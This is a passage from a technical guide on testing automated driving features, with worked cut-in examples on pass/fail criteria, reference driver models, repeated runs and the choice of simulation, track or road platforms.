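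The sampling also found faults. Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout after replanning its path around a car that was edging in. Its developers fixed the problem. This was still an easy test of the estimator, because a system that crashes about every 330 miles would crash about 100 times in 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation. Importance sampling would save the most work at the human crash rate, where 100 crashes would take over 33 million miles.

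Subset simulation avoids choosing q in advance by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, one cut-in in ten might bring the cars within 3 seconds of a collision, one in ten of those within 2 seconds, and so on. Four such steps and a final step with a 20% chance of a crash give a crash probability of 0.1⁴ × 0.2 = 0.00002. At 1,000 runs per step, that takes 5,000 runs. The practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar methods, but report difficulty when scenarios have many parameters.

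The same reasoning applies to road tests on deliberately difficult routes. Testers probably learn more from a kilometre through busy motorway junctions than from a quiet one, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) found no literature calculating how much ordinary driving such routes can replace.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search that is rewarded for collisions can easily cause them by making a car swerve in two metres ahead of the vehicle under test. *SaFeR* (2026) measured this by having a second, reactive planner drive each generated scenario. The planner could survive a disproportionately low share of the scenarios from the generator that produced the most collisions, so most of that generator's collisions were probably unavoidable. However, the planner has weaknesses, and a better system might handle a scenario that defeats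 it.

Other filters use a physical limit. Warner and colleagues classed a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking above 7 m/s², the lorry's maximum. Four of the nine collisions from the diffusion method met this criterion. But the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so the lorry might have avoided some of them by braking earlier. This kind of filter can therefore class a collision as unavoidable when a slow reaction caused it.

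*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the last two seconds before impact and treats its result as only weak evidence of a correctable weakness in the system. Suppose the motorway feature runs into a stationary queue at 130 km/h without braking. Two seconds before impact it is 72 m away, and stopping at 7 m/s² takes 93 m, so braking could no longer prevent the crash. If the feature had detected the queue from 150 m, braking at about 5 m/s² would have been enough.

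Humeniuk and colleagues apply their filter at the start of the other car's manoeuvre, so a late reaction by the tested car does not excuse a crash. Their safe distance assumes that both cars brake at up to 5 m/s², that the tested car reacts in 0.2 seconds, and that 5 m must remain between them. For the concrete cut-in, with the tested car at 120 km/h and the other at 90 km/h, this gives about 60 m. If the other car cut in 25 m ahead and the tested car hit it, the filter would discard the crash as the other driver's fault, although the tested car could have avoided it by braking at 1.7 m/s² after half a second. A strict filter can therefore remove the tests that distinguish a good system from a mediocre one.

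It is often fairer to compare the crash with what a model of a competent driver would have done, and *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses three such models. Whichever filter the team uses, it should keep the rejected cases, because it can use some of them to test the separate requirement on impact speed. An estimate of the total crash rate also has to include unavoidable crashes, because people get hurt in those too.

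### Removing near-duplicates

Searches tend to find the same fault repeatedly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that did not affect how the tested vehicle should drive.

The simplest way to find duplicates is to compare parameters, for example by treating cut-ins as the same if their gaps differ by no more than 5 m. This is quick, but de Gelder and colleagues point out that it does not account for differences in difficulty. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, gaps of 75 m and 80 m need almost the same gentle braking, but increasing the gap from 20 m to 25 m reduces the required braking from 7.4 to 5.3 m/s², which crosses the limit in requirement E1. The team can therefore merge similar tests freely when they are far from the limit, but should space tests closely near it.

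Comparing complete trajectories captures how the vehicles interact, but it takes more computing, and movements long before the dangerous moment can distort the result. Experts can choose features that focus on that moment. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) instead trains a model to recognise scenarios that depict the same situation even when their descriptions differ.

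Humeniuk and colleagues removed duplicate crashes in two stages. They first compared the cars' relative positions and speeds in the last eight steps before each collision. They then turned each remaining crash into a list of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collision", and counted how many events they had to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into another. Grouping similar lists reduced about 200 failures per controller to about 12 patterns, including one in which the tested car copied the other car's lane change too closely and hit it. The number of patterns depends on settings they tuned on about 100 hand-sorted examples.

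Crashes with the same sequence of events can have different causes. In one cut-in the feature may detect the other car too late, and in another it may detect the car in time but brake too gently. If the team keeps only one of these tests, engineers may fix one cause and miss the other. It is safer to keep several tests from each group, including the mildest crash and the hardest cut-in that the feature handled without crashing, and to rerun the whole group after a fix.

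The team should not remove duplicates from a random sample before estimating a probability. Repeats of a common event, such as a cut-in, reflect how often it occurs, so deleting them would make rare events look more frequent than they are. If limited storage or track time forces the team to drop tests, it should record how many sampled tests each remaining one represents and weight it by that number in the estimate.

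## Deciding whether a test is passed

Each chosen test needs a pass/fail criterion, a measurable rule for judging from the recording whether the vehicle passed. The obvious criterion, "no collision", is not enough on its own because it fails some vehicles that drove well and passes others that drove badly.

### Why "no collision" is not enough

Crashes caused by another road user, which the filters described earlier are meant to remove, are common in simulated tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites a set of simulated tests in which the other vehicles were responsible for all 1,109 crashes. Among 192 crashes from another tool, AV-Fuzzer, a manual check attributed 151 to the other vehicles. A team that counted these as failures would spend most of its time looking for faults its feature doesn't have.

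A vehicle can also avoid a crash by luck. In an example from the same paper, a car joins a main road while another car approaches on it at the same speed. If each car's danger zone extends 5 m either side of the merging point, they can collide only when their distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. In all other cases the joining car passes the test, even if its software never detected the other car.

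The same thing happens in real traffic. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, reconstructed 38 cut-ins from the SHRP2 study in which the driver behind had narrowly avoided a crash. They then removed that driver's reaction and let the car continue at constant speed. In 14 of the 38 cut-ins, the cars still did not collide. The motorway team can screen its tests the same way by first running each cut-in with a simulated car that does not react. If that car avoids a collision, a pass is weak evidence about the feature.

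A system that brakes needlessly also passes the cut-in test, though it can endanger the driver behind. To detect needless braking, the team can pair each cut-in with a decoy, in which the other car drifts towards the lane marking and goes back, and apply the requirement written after the lorry incident.

### What a criterion can measure

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that simulated testing concentrates on avoiding collisions and neglects the rest of good driving. For a cut-in, a team could use any of these:

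| Measure | Possible criterion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No contact, or a limit on impact speed | Luck and needless braking |
| Closeness to a collision | Time to collision stays above 1 s | Some crashes, as explained below |
| Traffic rules | Safe distance again within 5 s | Danger during those 5 s |
| Smoothness and traffic flow | No hard braking when gentle braking is enough | A gentle response that comes too late |
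| Fallback | Takeover request, then a stop in a suitable place if nobody responds | The quality of ordinary driving |

An outcome criterion can allow for partial success. When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The team could write its separate requirement for unavoidable cut-ins in the same form.

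Surrogate measures stand in for crashes, which are too rare to count. The best known is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a point and the next one reaching it. A third is the steady braking needed to avoid contact, starting at once. They can rank the same situations very differently:

| Situation | Time to collision | Braking needed | Post-encroachment time at constant speed |
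|---|---|---|---|
| At 120 km/h, a car 25 m ahead and 30 km/h slower | 3.0 s | 1.4 m/s² | 0.75 s |
| At 120 km/h, a car 10 m ahead at the same speed | None | 0 | 0.3 s |
| At 130 km/h, a stationary queue 72 m ahead | 2.0 s | 9.1 m/s² | None |

Only post-encroachment time shows that the second car is dangerously close. The queue is the worst case, but post-encroachment time is useless there because the queue never leaves the conflict point. The measure is best suited to crossing paths, where each road user passes the conflict point once.

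A surrogate measure can even miss a crash. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, simulated 362 recorded cut-ins at ten starting distances each. In some runs, the car cutting in hit the tested car from the side without ever being in front of it. The software never calculated a time to collision for these runs, so they did not break the 1-second limit. A surrogate criterion therefore needs a collision check as well.

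Compliance with a rule can be scored as a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose that five seconds after a cut-in, the feature and the car ahead are both travelling at 90 km/h, and the braking formula for safe distance requires 9.0 m. Two versions of the software that are 12 m and 9.1 m behind both pass, but their margins are 3 m and 0.1 m, and the second would probably fail a slightly harder test. For a rule that must hold at every moment, the score is the smallest margin in the recording. For a rule with a deadline, it is the largest margin reached in time. Margins in metres and in m/s² can't be added, so the team has to divide each by its limit or report them separately. Some rules, such as the duty to ask the user to take over, have no useful margin.

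The best source of numbers for smoothness and traffic flow is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the older rules on automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. After a cut-in, the vehicle must restore its distance without harsh braking unless an emergency manoeuvre is necessary. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent when braking below 5 m/s² could not avoid the crash. In the mild 25 m cut-in, where 1.7 m/s² is enough, a feature that brakes at 6 m/s² avoids the collision but should still fail. When the vehicle itself changes lanes, it must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². The regulation also calls for strategies against string instability, in which each following car brakes harder than the one in front. A team can test for this by simulating several cars behind the feature.

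The fallback needs its own criteria because a car that stops in the left lane of a motorway may still pass a test that only checks for collisions. The United Nations allows lane keeping above 60 km/h only if the vehicle can change lanes while bringing itself to a safer state. The vehicle must not normally start that lane change in the first three seconds. A tester would check that the feature issued the takeover request, still handled cut-ins while waiting for the driver (requirement B1), and stopped where the manufacturer had declared it would.

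### The cut-in rule, worked through

Regulation 157 also sets a threshold for cut-ins. The vehicle has to avoid the collision if the time to collision, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking, is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. The first term comes from the physics of braking. Losing a closing speed v at 6 m/s² uses up a distance of v²/(2 × 6), and dividing that by v gives a time. The 0.35 s allows for the delay before full braking. The threshold applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

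For a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The European Commission uses the same structure for fully automated vehicles, v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2, where β is the braking, ρ the time to start braking and τ the time for the brakes to reach full force. Its values depend on who is on board:

| | UN Regulation 157 | EU 2022/1426, passengers seated and belted | EU 2022/1426, passengers standing or unbelted |
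|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed braking | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Allowance for delay | 0.35 s | 0.25 s | 0.16 s |
| Threshold at 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 1.08 s | 2.24 s |
| Gap at 10 m/s | 11.8 m | 10.8 m | 22.4 m |

The values in the last column protect standing passengers from falls but put people in the other car at greater risk. If a car cuts in 15 m ahead, a shuttle has to avoid hitting it when its passengers are belted, but not when they are standing.

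The EU regulation also requires vehicles to meet these values "independently of environmental conditions", which is hard to do on slippery roads. With the 2.9 m/s² of braking available on the slippery road described earlier, a vehicle closing at 10 m/s needs 1.95 s. Under the rule it has 1.08 s, or 1.80 s if it reacts as soon as the 0.72 s of visible movement begins. As with requirement E1, the manufacturer would have to lower the speed on such roads or exclude them from the ODD.

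For valet parking, the European Commission dropped the formula in 2026 and requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. At 30 km/h, with the same braking and delay, a car needs about 8 m to stop, so it couldn't avoid a child who runs out from behind a pillar 3 m ahead. The car can therefore meet the requirement only if it slows down wherever it can't see far enough to stop in time.

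### Two model drivers, one cut-in

A reference driver model is more general than a fixed formula, which suits one manoeuvre, because testers can put a simulated competent driver in any situation the vehicle faced. If the model avoids the collision, the collision was preventable and the vehicle should have avoided it too. Regulation 157 describes two such models and allows assessors to take guidance from either.

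In the *careful-driver model*, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 s. The braking builds up to about 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 s.

The *fuzzy safety model* predicts whether the other car will enter its path before it has passed that car. If so, it compares the gap with two distances, one that is safe with comfortable braking (4 m/s²) and one that is safe only with hard braking (6 m/s²). As the gap shrinks from the first distance to the second, the danger rises gradually from 0 to 1 (hence "fuzzy"), and the braking increases with it. The model's reaction time is 0.75 s.

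Suppose the feature is doing 120 km/h when a car doing 70 km/h pulls out, drifting sideways at 1 m/s, with a gap of 25 m when it touches the marking. The lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m wide. Applying the two models by hand gives:

| | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the cut-in | 0.48 s before the car touches the marking | 0.85 s before |
| Starts braking | 0.68 s after | 0.10 s before |
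| Gap at that moment | 15.6 m | 26.4 m |
| Result | Hits the car at about 15 km/h | Avoids it with just under 3 m to spare |
| Classification | Unpreventable | Preventable |

If the feature crashed in this test, the crash would be excused under one model but not the other. Under the formula, the feature is only just exempt from the duty to avoid the crash, because when the other car is 0.3 m past the marking, the time to collision is 1.50 s and the threshold is 1.51 s. The invented requirement E1 does demand avoidance, since the braking needed is under its limit. So does another sentence in Regulation 157, which requires the vehicle to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another one. The United Nations expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards, so a model driver is best treated as a minimum.

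### How well the models match people

Olleja and colleagues ran both models on their 38 near-crashes. The careful-driver model braked in 34 of them, later than the real driver in 27, with a median delay of 0.5 s. It crashed in three events where the real drivers had avoided a crash. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, five times by more than two seconds. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

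The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. People react faster to sudden threats, but the careful-driver model takes 1.15 s however urgent the situation is. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) found that people in simulated emergencies responded markedly faster in the more critical of two scenarios. The paper's model reproduced this, with median reaction times mostly within 0.2 s of the human ones.

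The comparison has weaknesses. The 38 events were chosen as near-crashes, so no human driver crashed in them, although only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the sample left out people who were distracted or who steered away. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were average or slightly worse, which would make the careful-driver model's late braking look even less competent. Their sample is small, but it is enough evidence not to excuse an automated system's crash just because that model also crashed.

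An overcautious model causes the opposite problem. Suppose a car drifts slightly in its lane, steadies, and two seconds later swerves across the lane marking. The fuzzy model slows at the first drift and avoids the crash, so the test counts the crash as preventable, though a careful human might have seen no reason to slow. Olleja and colleagues also report that *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* applied the fuzzy model to ordinary motorway recordings, where it often braked for vehicles that never crossed the marking. A feature that copied this model would fail the decoy tests.

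### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017 as a way to decide who is to blame for a crash. Its safe distance behind another car is

d = v·ρ + ½·α·ρ² + (v + α·ρ)² / 2b₁ − w² / 2b₂

Here v is the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed and ρ the reaction time. The term α is the hardest the rear car might accelerate before it reacts, b₁ the least it will brake afterwards, and b₂ the hardest the front car could brake. This is the earlier braking formula with the more pessimistic assumption that the rear car accelerates at α until it reacts.

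With ρ = 0.5 s, α = 2 m/s², b₁ = 6 m/s² and b₂ = 7 m/s², the car that pulled out at 70 km/h should have left about 88 m. It left 25 m, so its driver created the danger. Once the sideways distance is also unsafe, the feature has to make the *proper response*, braking at 6 m/s² or more after half a second. Here that would avoid contact. Under RSS, a vehicle that responds properly and still crashes is not responsible.

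RSS is useful as a pass/fail criterion because a computer can check it at every moment of a recording. However, the result depends heavily on the chosen parameters. Lowering b₁ from 6 to 4 m/s² raises the safe distance in this example from 88 to 137 m, so "complies with RSS" means little until the company states its parameters. The proper response also begins only when the distances are already unsafe, so a feature could comply without slowing early, as a careful driver would, for a car that is obviously about to pull out.

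### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo built a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its reaction time varies with the situation, because Waymo's researchers estimated it from how quickly each situation became surprising to real drivers.

In 2022 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo simulated 16 conflicts from the reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with either NIEON, a model of an always attentive driver, or the company's software as the road user who had to respond. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The software prevented only two more crashes than NIEON, which is too few to show that it is better in general, and Waymo had built both. The result does show that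 an always attentive driver is a demanding standard, since the real drivers prevented none of these crashes.

Waymo then gathered stronger evidence on the road. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues reported that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier standard than NIEON, but the comparison uses real crashes. Crash rates describe a whole fleet after release, so a test programme still needs a reference driver to assess individual cases, such as a simulated cut-in, before release.

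### When the same test gives different results

Even a simulator can produce different results from the same file if the timing of the software's calculations varies. Liu and colleagues ran each of their 36 cut-ins three times with Autoware. One cut-in earned the grade "aggressive" in the second round only. In that run the two cars had started slightly overlapping, side by side, so the grade reflected the set-up more than the driving. If the runs did match, the team needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the feature has a fixed chance of colliding each time it meets a certain preventable cut-in. Its chance of passing depends on the rule:

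| Rule for a pass | 1% chance of collision | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no collision | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| At least two of three runs without a collision | Over 99.9% | 97% | 78% |
| Ten runs, no collision in any | 90% | 35% | 3% |

A test is easier to pass on the majority of three runs than on a single run, even though it takes three times the work. Rerunning a failed test until it passes is worse, because a feature that collides half the time would pass within three attempts seven times out of eight.

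A single collision in a preventable cut-in should be enough to fail the test, because customers will meet the same situation many times. Limits on comfort can be looser. The team might require that braking stay under 2 m/s² in 95% of runs, since occasional harder braking harms nobody. The test plan should set how many collision-free runs are needed to support a claim about a rare failure.

Repeating one cut-in also doesn't show how the feature handles similar ones. A pass at 25 m doesn't guarantee a pass at 35 m, although engineers often assume that a vehicle that passes a hard test would pass an easier one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* examined eight open-source systems and found that most violated this assumption or a related one, that a vehicle that passes a manoeuvre would also pass it when started from any point partway through.

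### Judging one scenario and judging a set

Regulation 157 contains both kinds of standard. A tester can apply its ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions one scenario at a time. The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, and a tester can assess this only across a set of scenarios.

The two can give different results. Suppose the feature collides in 4 of 1,000 cut-ins and the reference driver in 12. The feature is safer overall. But if the reference driver easily avoided two of the feature's four crashes, those two point to a specific fault that should be fixed despite the good average. Olleja and colleagues argue that a system should never crash where a competent model driver does not.

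A feature can also pass every run and do badly across the whole set. Braking at 1.9 m/s² in a mild cut-in meets requirement N1. If the feature does this in 500 mild cut-ins where most people would only lift off the accelerator, it will annoy the drivers behind and probably its owner. Whether a feature is judged too cautious depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues rated 98 of Autoware's 108 runs "ultra-conservative" by time to collision, but only 20 by smallest gap.

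Targets for the whole set can come from accident statistics. The EU regulation mentions 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which at an average of 100 km/h is one death per billion kilometres. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example. The manufacturer chooses its own criterion, such as deaths per kilometre or per trip, and has to justify it by comparison with similar transport. A single run cannot meet or miss such a target, so to compare its test results with the target, the team has to weight each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario occurs and how severe the crashes would be.

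### Fixed thresholds or judgement

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that a test method must state its criteria clearly, define them objectively enough to leave no room for arbitrary interpretation, and give reproducible results. Writing down the expected result before each run, as recommended earlier, serves the same purpose.

Fixed thresholds meet these demands best, but a manufacturer can tune its product to them. In De Gelder and Op den Camp's study, one of the four simulated drivers was built directly from the cut-in formula in Regulation 157. It waited until the time to collision fell below the threshold, then braked at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s. It broke the limits on time to collision and on braking difficulty far more often than the careful-driver model did. A feature designed only to satisfy the formula would drive the same way. Hidden test variations and a second criterion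 make such tuning less useful.

Thresholds are also less reproducible than they look. Olleja and colleagues started the careful-driver model's reaction when the other car left the middle of its lane. de Gelder and Op den Camp describe the model as braking 0.6 s after the time to collision drops below 2 s. Taken literally, that version would start braking about 0.3 s sooner in the 25 m cut-in at 70 km/h and would just avoid the collision. The verdicts also changed significantly when de Gelder and Op den Camp replaced the recorded movements of the other car with constant speeds, as Regulation 157 does. Adding other details of its movement brought the verdicts closer to the originals. A threshold is therefore reproducible only if the company also publishes the model's code and the exact scenario files.

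Experts handle situations that no formula anticipated better than formulas do. If a police officer waves traffic onto the hard shoulder, for example, a reviewer can see that the feature was right to cross a solid line. But people can't watch 10,000 simulated runs, and two reviewers may disagree about the same run. Language models could review the runs instead. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found in 2025 that their verdicts on who was responsible sometimes differed from human ones. Newer models are probably better, but a team would still have to check a sample of their verdicts.

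The EU regulation offers a reasonable compromise. Its cut-in values are the default, and a manufacturer may depart from them if it documents its own measures and assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service. The motorway team could similarly use fixed thresholds for known situations and human review for runs that no threshold fits or that pass by a tiny margin. Two reviewers should judge each of those runs separately so that the team can measure how often they agree. If each reviewer passes about half the runs, they would agree about half the time by chance, so agreement on 70 of 100 runs is poor. When reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of run, the requirement is probably unclear, and the team should rewrite it before testing again.

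## Dividing tests among simulation, track and road

A pass in simulation is weak evidence if the simulated brakes were better than the real ones. Each test case therefore needs a platform that gives a trustworthy result. The team should choose the platform before the run, partly because R185 requires combined evidence from simulation, track and road.

### Five platforms

In any test of an automated vehicle short of ordinary road driving, some parts are real and a computer or a test crew imitates the rest. The usual platforms differ in which parts are real:

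| Platform | What is real | What it costs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only simulation | The feature's software | Computing time; thousands of runs can go in parallel | Whether real sensors, tyres and computers behave like their models |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the vehicle's own computer, sometimes with other parts such as the brakes | A laboratory rig, which runs no faster than real time | How the whole car moves on a real road |
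| Vehicle in the loop | Also the car itself, driving on an empty track among virtual traffic | A car, a track and a crew | Whether the sensors would detect a real vehicle, since a computer supplies their data |
| Proving ground | Everything except the traffic, which the crew stages | The same, plus dummy vehicles and days of waiting for the right weather | How drivers who are not part of the test react |
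| Public road | Everything | A crew and a long distance for each useful event | A chosen situation on demand, or the same one twice |

These labels are imprecise. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that "hardware in the loop" does not specify which parts are real. They record six components separately: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the vehicle's own position, the steering and brakes, and the computer with its software. A team buying tests from a supplier can ask for the same six entries.

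Mixed-reality testing falls between vehicle in the loop and the proving ground. The car drives on a real track with its real camera, and software draws a virtual vehicle into the images before the feature receives them.

A test can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In a closed-loop test, the feature's braking changes what its sensors receive next. In an open-loop test, the feature processes a fixed recording that its decisions can't change. An open-loop test can show whether the feature detected a car cutting in, but not whether it would have stopped in time.

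### Matching a test case to a platform

The team first lists what must be realistic for the test result to be valid, such as the camera's response to glare, the grip of the tyres or a pedestrian's reaction to an approaching car. It then picks the cheapest platform that reproduces everything on the list well enough.

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) uses validity domains, which offer one way to define *adequate*. A model's validity domain is the set of conditions under which its results are good enough for the purpose. The paper's worked example compares a software simulation, a hardware-in-the-loop bench and a test vehicle. The bench has two models of the vehicle's motion, each with its own validity domain, so the team has to choose a model as well as a platform. Someone also has to establish the domains, a problem that *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration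 of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) addresses.

Here is the procedure applied to four invented cut-in tests. In each, the feature drives at 120 km/h and another car cuts in 25 m ahead.

| Test | What has to be real | Cheapest adequate platform | Second platform for a few repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dry road, other car 30 km/h slower | The feature's decisions | Software-only simulation | Proving ground |
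| 2. As test 1, but the front radar loses power as the car crosses the marking | The vehicle's computer and its timing | Hardware in the loop | Proving ground, at lower speed |
| 3. Wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, other car 35 km/h slower | Tyres and brakes | Vehicle in the loop, on a wetted track | Proving ground, with a dummy car |
| 4. As test 1, with low sun ahead | The camera, the light and the other car's body | Proving ground | Road recordings at the same sun angle |

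Test 1 needs braking of only 1.7 m/s², well below the tyres' limit, so a simple vehicle model is enough. In test 2, a simulator could switch off the radar data at an exact millisecond, but how soon the feature detects the loss depends on the real computer and its wiring.

Test 3 requires braking at 2.3 m/s² after a half-second delay, and the road allows about 2.9 m/s². If the simulated tyres had 25% too much grip, the system could pass in simulation but collide in reality. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses real tyres, and because the other car is virtual, a collision injures nobody. This method does not test whether spray would hide the other car, so the team needs a separate sensor test.

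Test 4 is the most awkward to arrange. Mixed reality would use the real sun, but software would have to simulate how its glare hides the car, which is the effect in doubt. At 50° north around the equinox, the sun takes about an hour to climb from the horizon to 10°, and the track has to point towards it.

No test in the table uses public roads as its main platform. Even at the highD rate of one cut-in every 13 km, a crew could drive for weeks without meeting the combination of conditions it wants to test. Road driving is still the only way to learn how ordinary drivers behind the vehicle respond when the feature brakes.

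The law may dictate where some tests take place. For fully automated vehicles, the European Union does not accept approval based solely on simulation. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, including a cut-in on the track. The track's characteristics, such as friction, must match the ODD. Dummy vehicles on mobile platforms may replace real cars if they have the characteristics that matter to the sensors. A foam car that reflects radar poorly would make the test harder than the real event, or impossible.

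Finally, the team repeats a sample of tests on the second platform. Suppose it simulates 500 cut-ins, repeats 30 of them, chosen at random, on a track, and gets the same verdict as the simulator every time. It can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the simulated verdicts are wrong, but that could still mean almost 50 wrong verdicts. The team should therefore also repeat tests that the feature only just passed, because a small simulator error is most likely to change those verdicts.

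### Allocating tests by software

With thousands of test cases, nobody can make these comparisons by hand. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, automated them. Their method starts from an ODD written as structured data, following ISO 34503, with some 300 attributes that a team can set. It has four steps:

1. For each test case, the team fills in the ODD attributes that the test requires, such as the height of the sun.
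2. It adds four ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They cover the protection of people during the test, the complexity the platform can handle, the realism of the surroundings, and how close the tested system is to the production version.
3. It fills in the same template for each platform, this time with what the platform can supply.
4. A program compares the two, attribute by attribute. Words and yes/no values must match, and a number in the test must not exceed the platform's number. One mismatch rules the platform out.

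The case study was an automated lorry that reverses to a loading dock in daylight. A camera on the dock checks that nobody is behind it. Low sun near the edge of the camera's view causes glare. The researchers judged that the CARLA simulator could not reproduce this glare reliably, so they lowered CARLA's rating for the tested system from 2 to 1 whenever the sun was no more than 10° above the horizon and within 10° of a certain compass direction. For the glare test, the program rejected CARLA and accepted a rig with a scale-model lorry.

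The program treats CARLA as poor at simulating glare only because the researchers wrote that into its description. The benefit is that the program applies the rule to every test case, and an assessor can read the rule and dispute it. The accepted platform also has a weakness, which Lambertenghi and colleagues note: physical tests at reduced scale do not by themselves establish what a full-size vehicle would do.

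Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison handles ranges badly. If a track's description gives a maximum of 35 °C, a test at −20 °C passes the check because −20 is less than 35. They also left out cost and scheduling, so the program finds the adequate platforms but the team still has to pick the cheapest. Three levels per rating are also coarse: in the four tests above, a wet track and a dry one might both score 3 for realism, and only the friction attribute would distinguish them.

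### Showing that a simulator can be trusted

The usual evidence for a simulator's accuracy is a comparison with track runs. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the process at Volvo Cars, which uses its simulator to verify safety requirements. Engineers choose a representative subset of scenarios and drive them on a test track. They synchronise the recordings and adjust the simulated scenario until the set speed and the other vehicle's path match the track run. Any remaining difference comes from the simulated car or its sensors.

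The recordings have to be closely synchronised, because at a closing speed of 30 km/h, a half-second offset between two of them looks like a 4 m error in the gap. The team also has to keep some track runs out of the tuning. If it adjusts the tyre model until the simulation fits all the runs, the good fit is no evidence that the simulation would fit any other run.

Track results vary as well. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues stress in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation* that proving-ground tests carry uncertainties, so a single run is a poor reference. If the motorway team drives test 1 five times on a track, the smallest gaps might be 9.0, 9.3, 9.3, 9.8 and 10.1 m, with an average of 9.5 m. The simulator gives 10.8 m, which is 1.3 m too optimistic and larger than any gap measured on the track.

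That error is harmless when more than 9 m remain. But if a harder cut-in ended with 1 m to spare in the same simulator, the real car might have collided. The team could treat every simulated pass with less than 2 m to spare as undecided and repeat it on the track.

Across many scenarios, the team needs more than the average error, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the simulated gap is 2 m too long in half the cases and 2 m too short in the other half, the average error is zero, but the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) is 2 m. Agreement between simulated and real pass/fail verdicts can also mislead. If the real car passes 98 of 100 tests, a simulator that never produces a failure will agree 98% of the time. The validation set therefore has to include tests that the real car fails, perhaps with an old software version.

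The result should be a written limit of use, such as dry road, 60 to 130 km/h and braking up to 6 m/s². Tests outside these limits go to another platform. The JRC guidance on the EU regulation has an appendix on judging the credibility of virtual tools.

Until this autumn there was no international scheme for judging a whole simulator. ISO (2026) published one on 7 October as ISO/PAS 34506. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists its three levels of qualification, and each suggests a question for the motorway team:

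| Level | A question the team might face |
|---|---|
| Performance of the simulator | How far do its results differ from the track runs? |
| Process of developing it | Did anyone repeat the validation after changing the tyre model? |
| Usage | Did an engineer run wet-road tests on a model validated only for dry roads? |

The second and third levels are needed because a simulator that matches the track perfectly can be wrong a few months later, either because it has been updated or because a new user is applying it to a purpose its developers never checked.

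Transport Canada funded the research that led to the scheme. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* describes an early form of it, which compared virtual results with runs at the department's test centre. The specification covers open-loop and closed-loop simulators and, according to ISO's description of the draft, may extend to hardware and vehicle in the loop. The specification does not cover validating individual models, such as a radar or tyre model, so the team needs separate evidence for those. It can support an application under R185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

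### How far simulated results differ from real ones

A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and gives false confidence, while one that is harder produces failures that the real car would not have, and engineers waste time on them.

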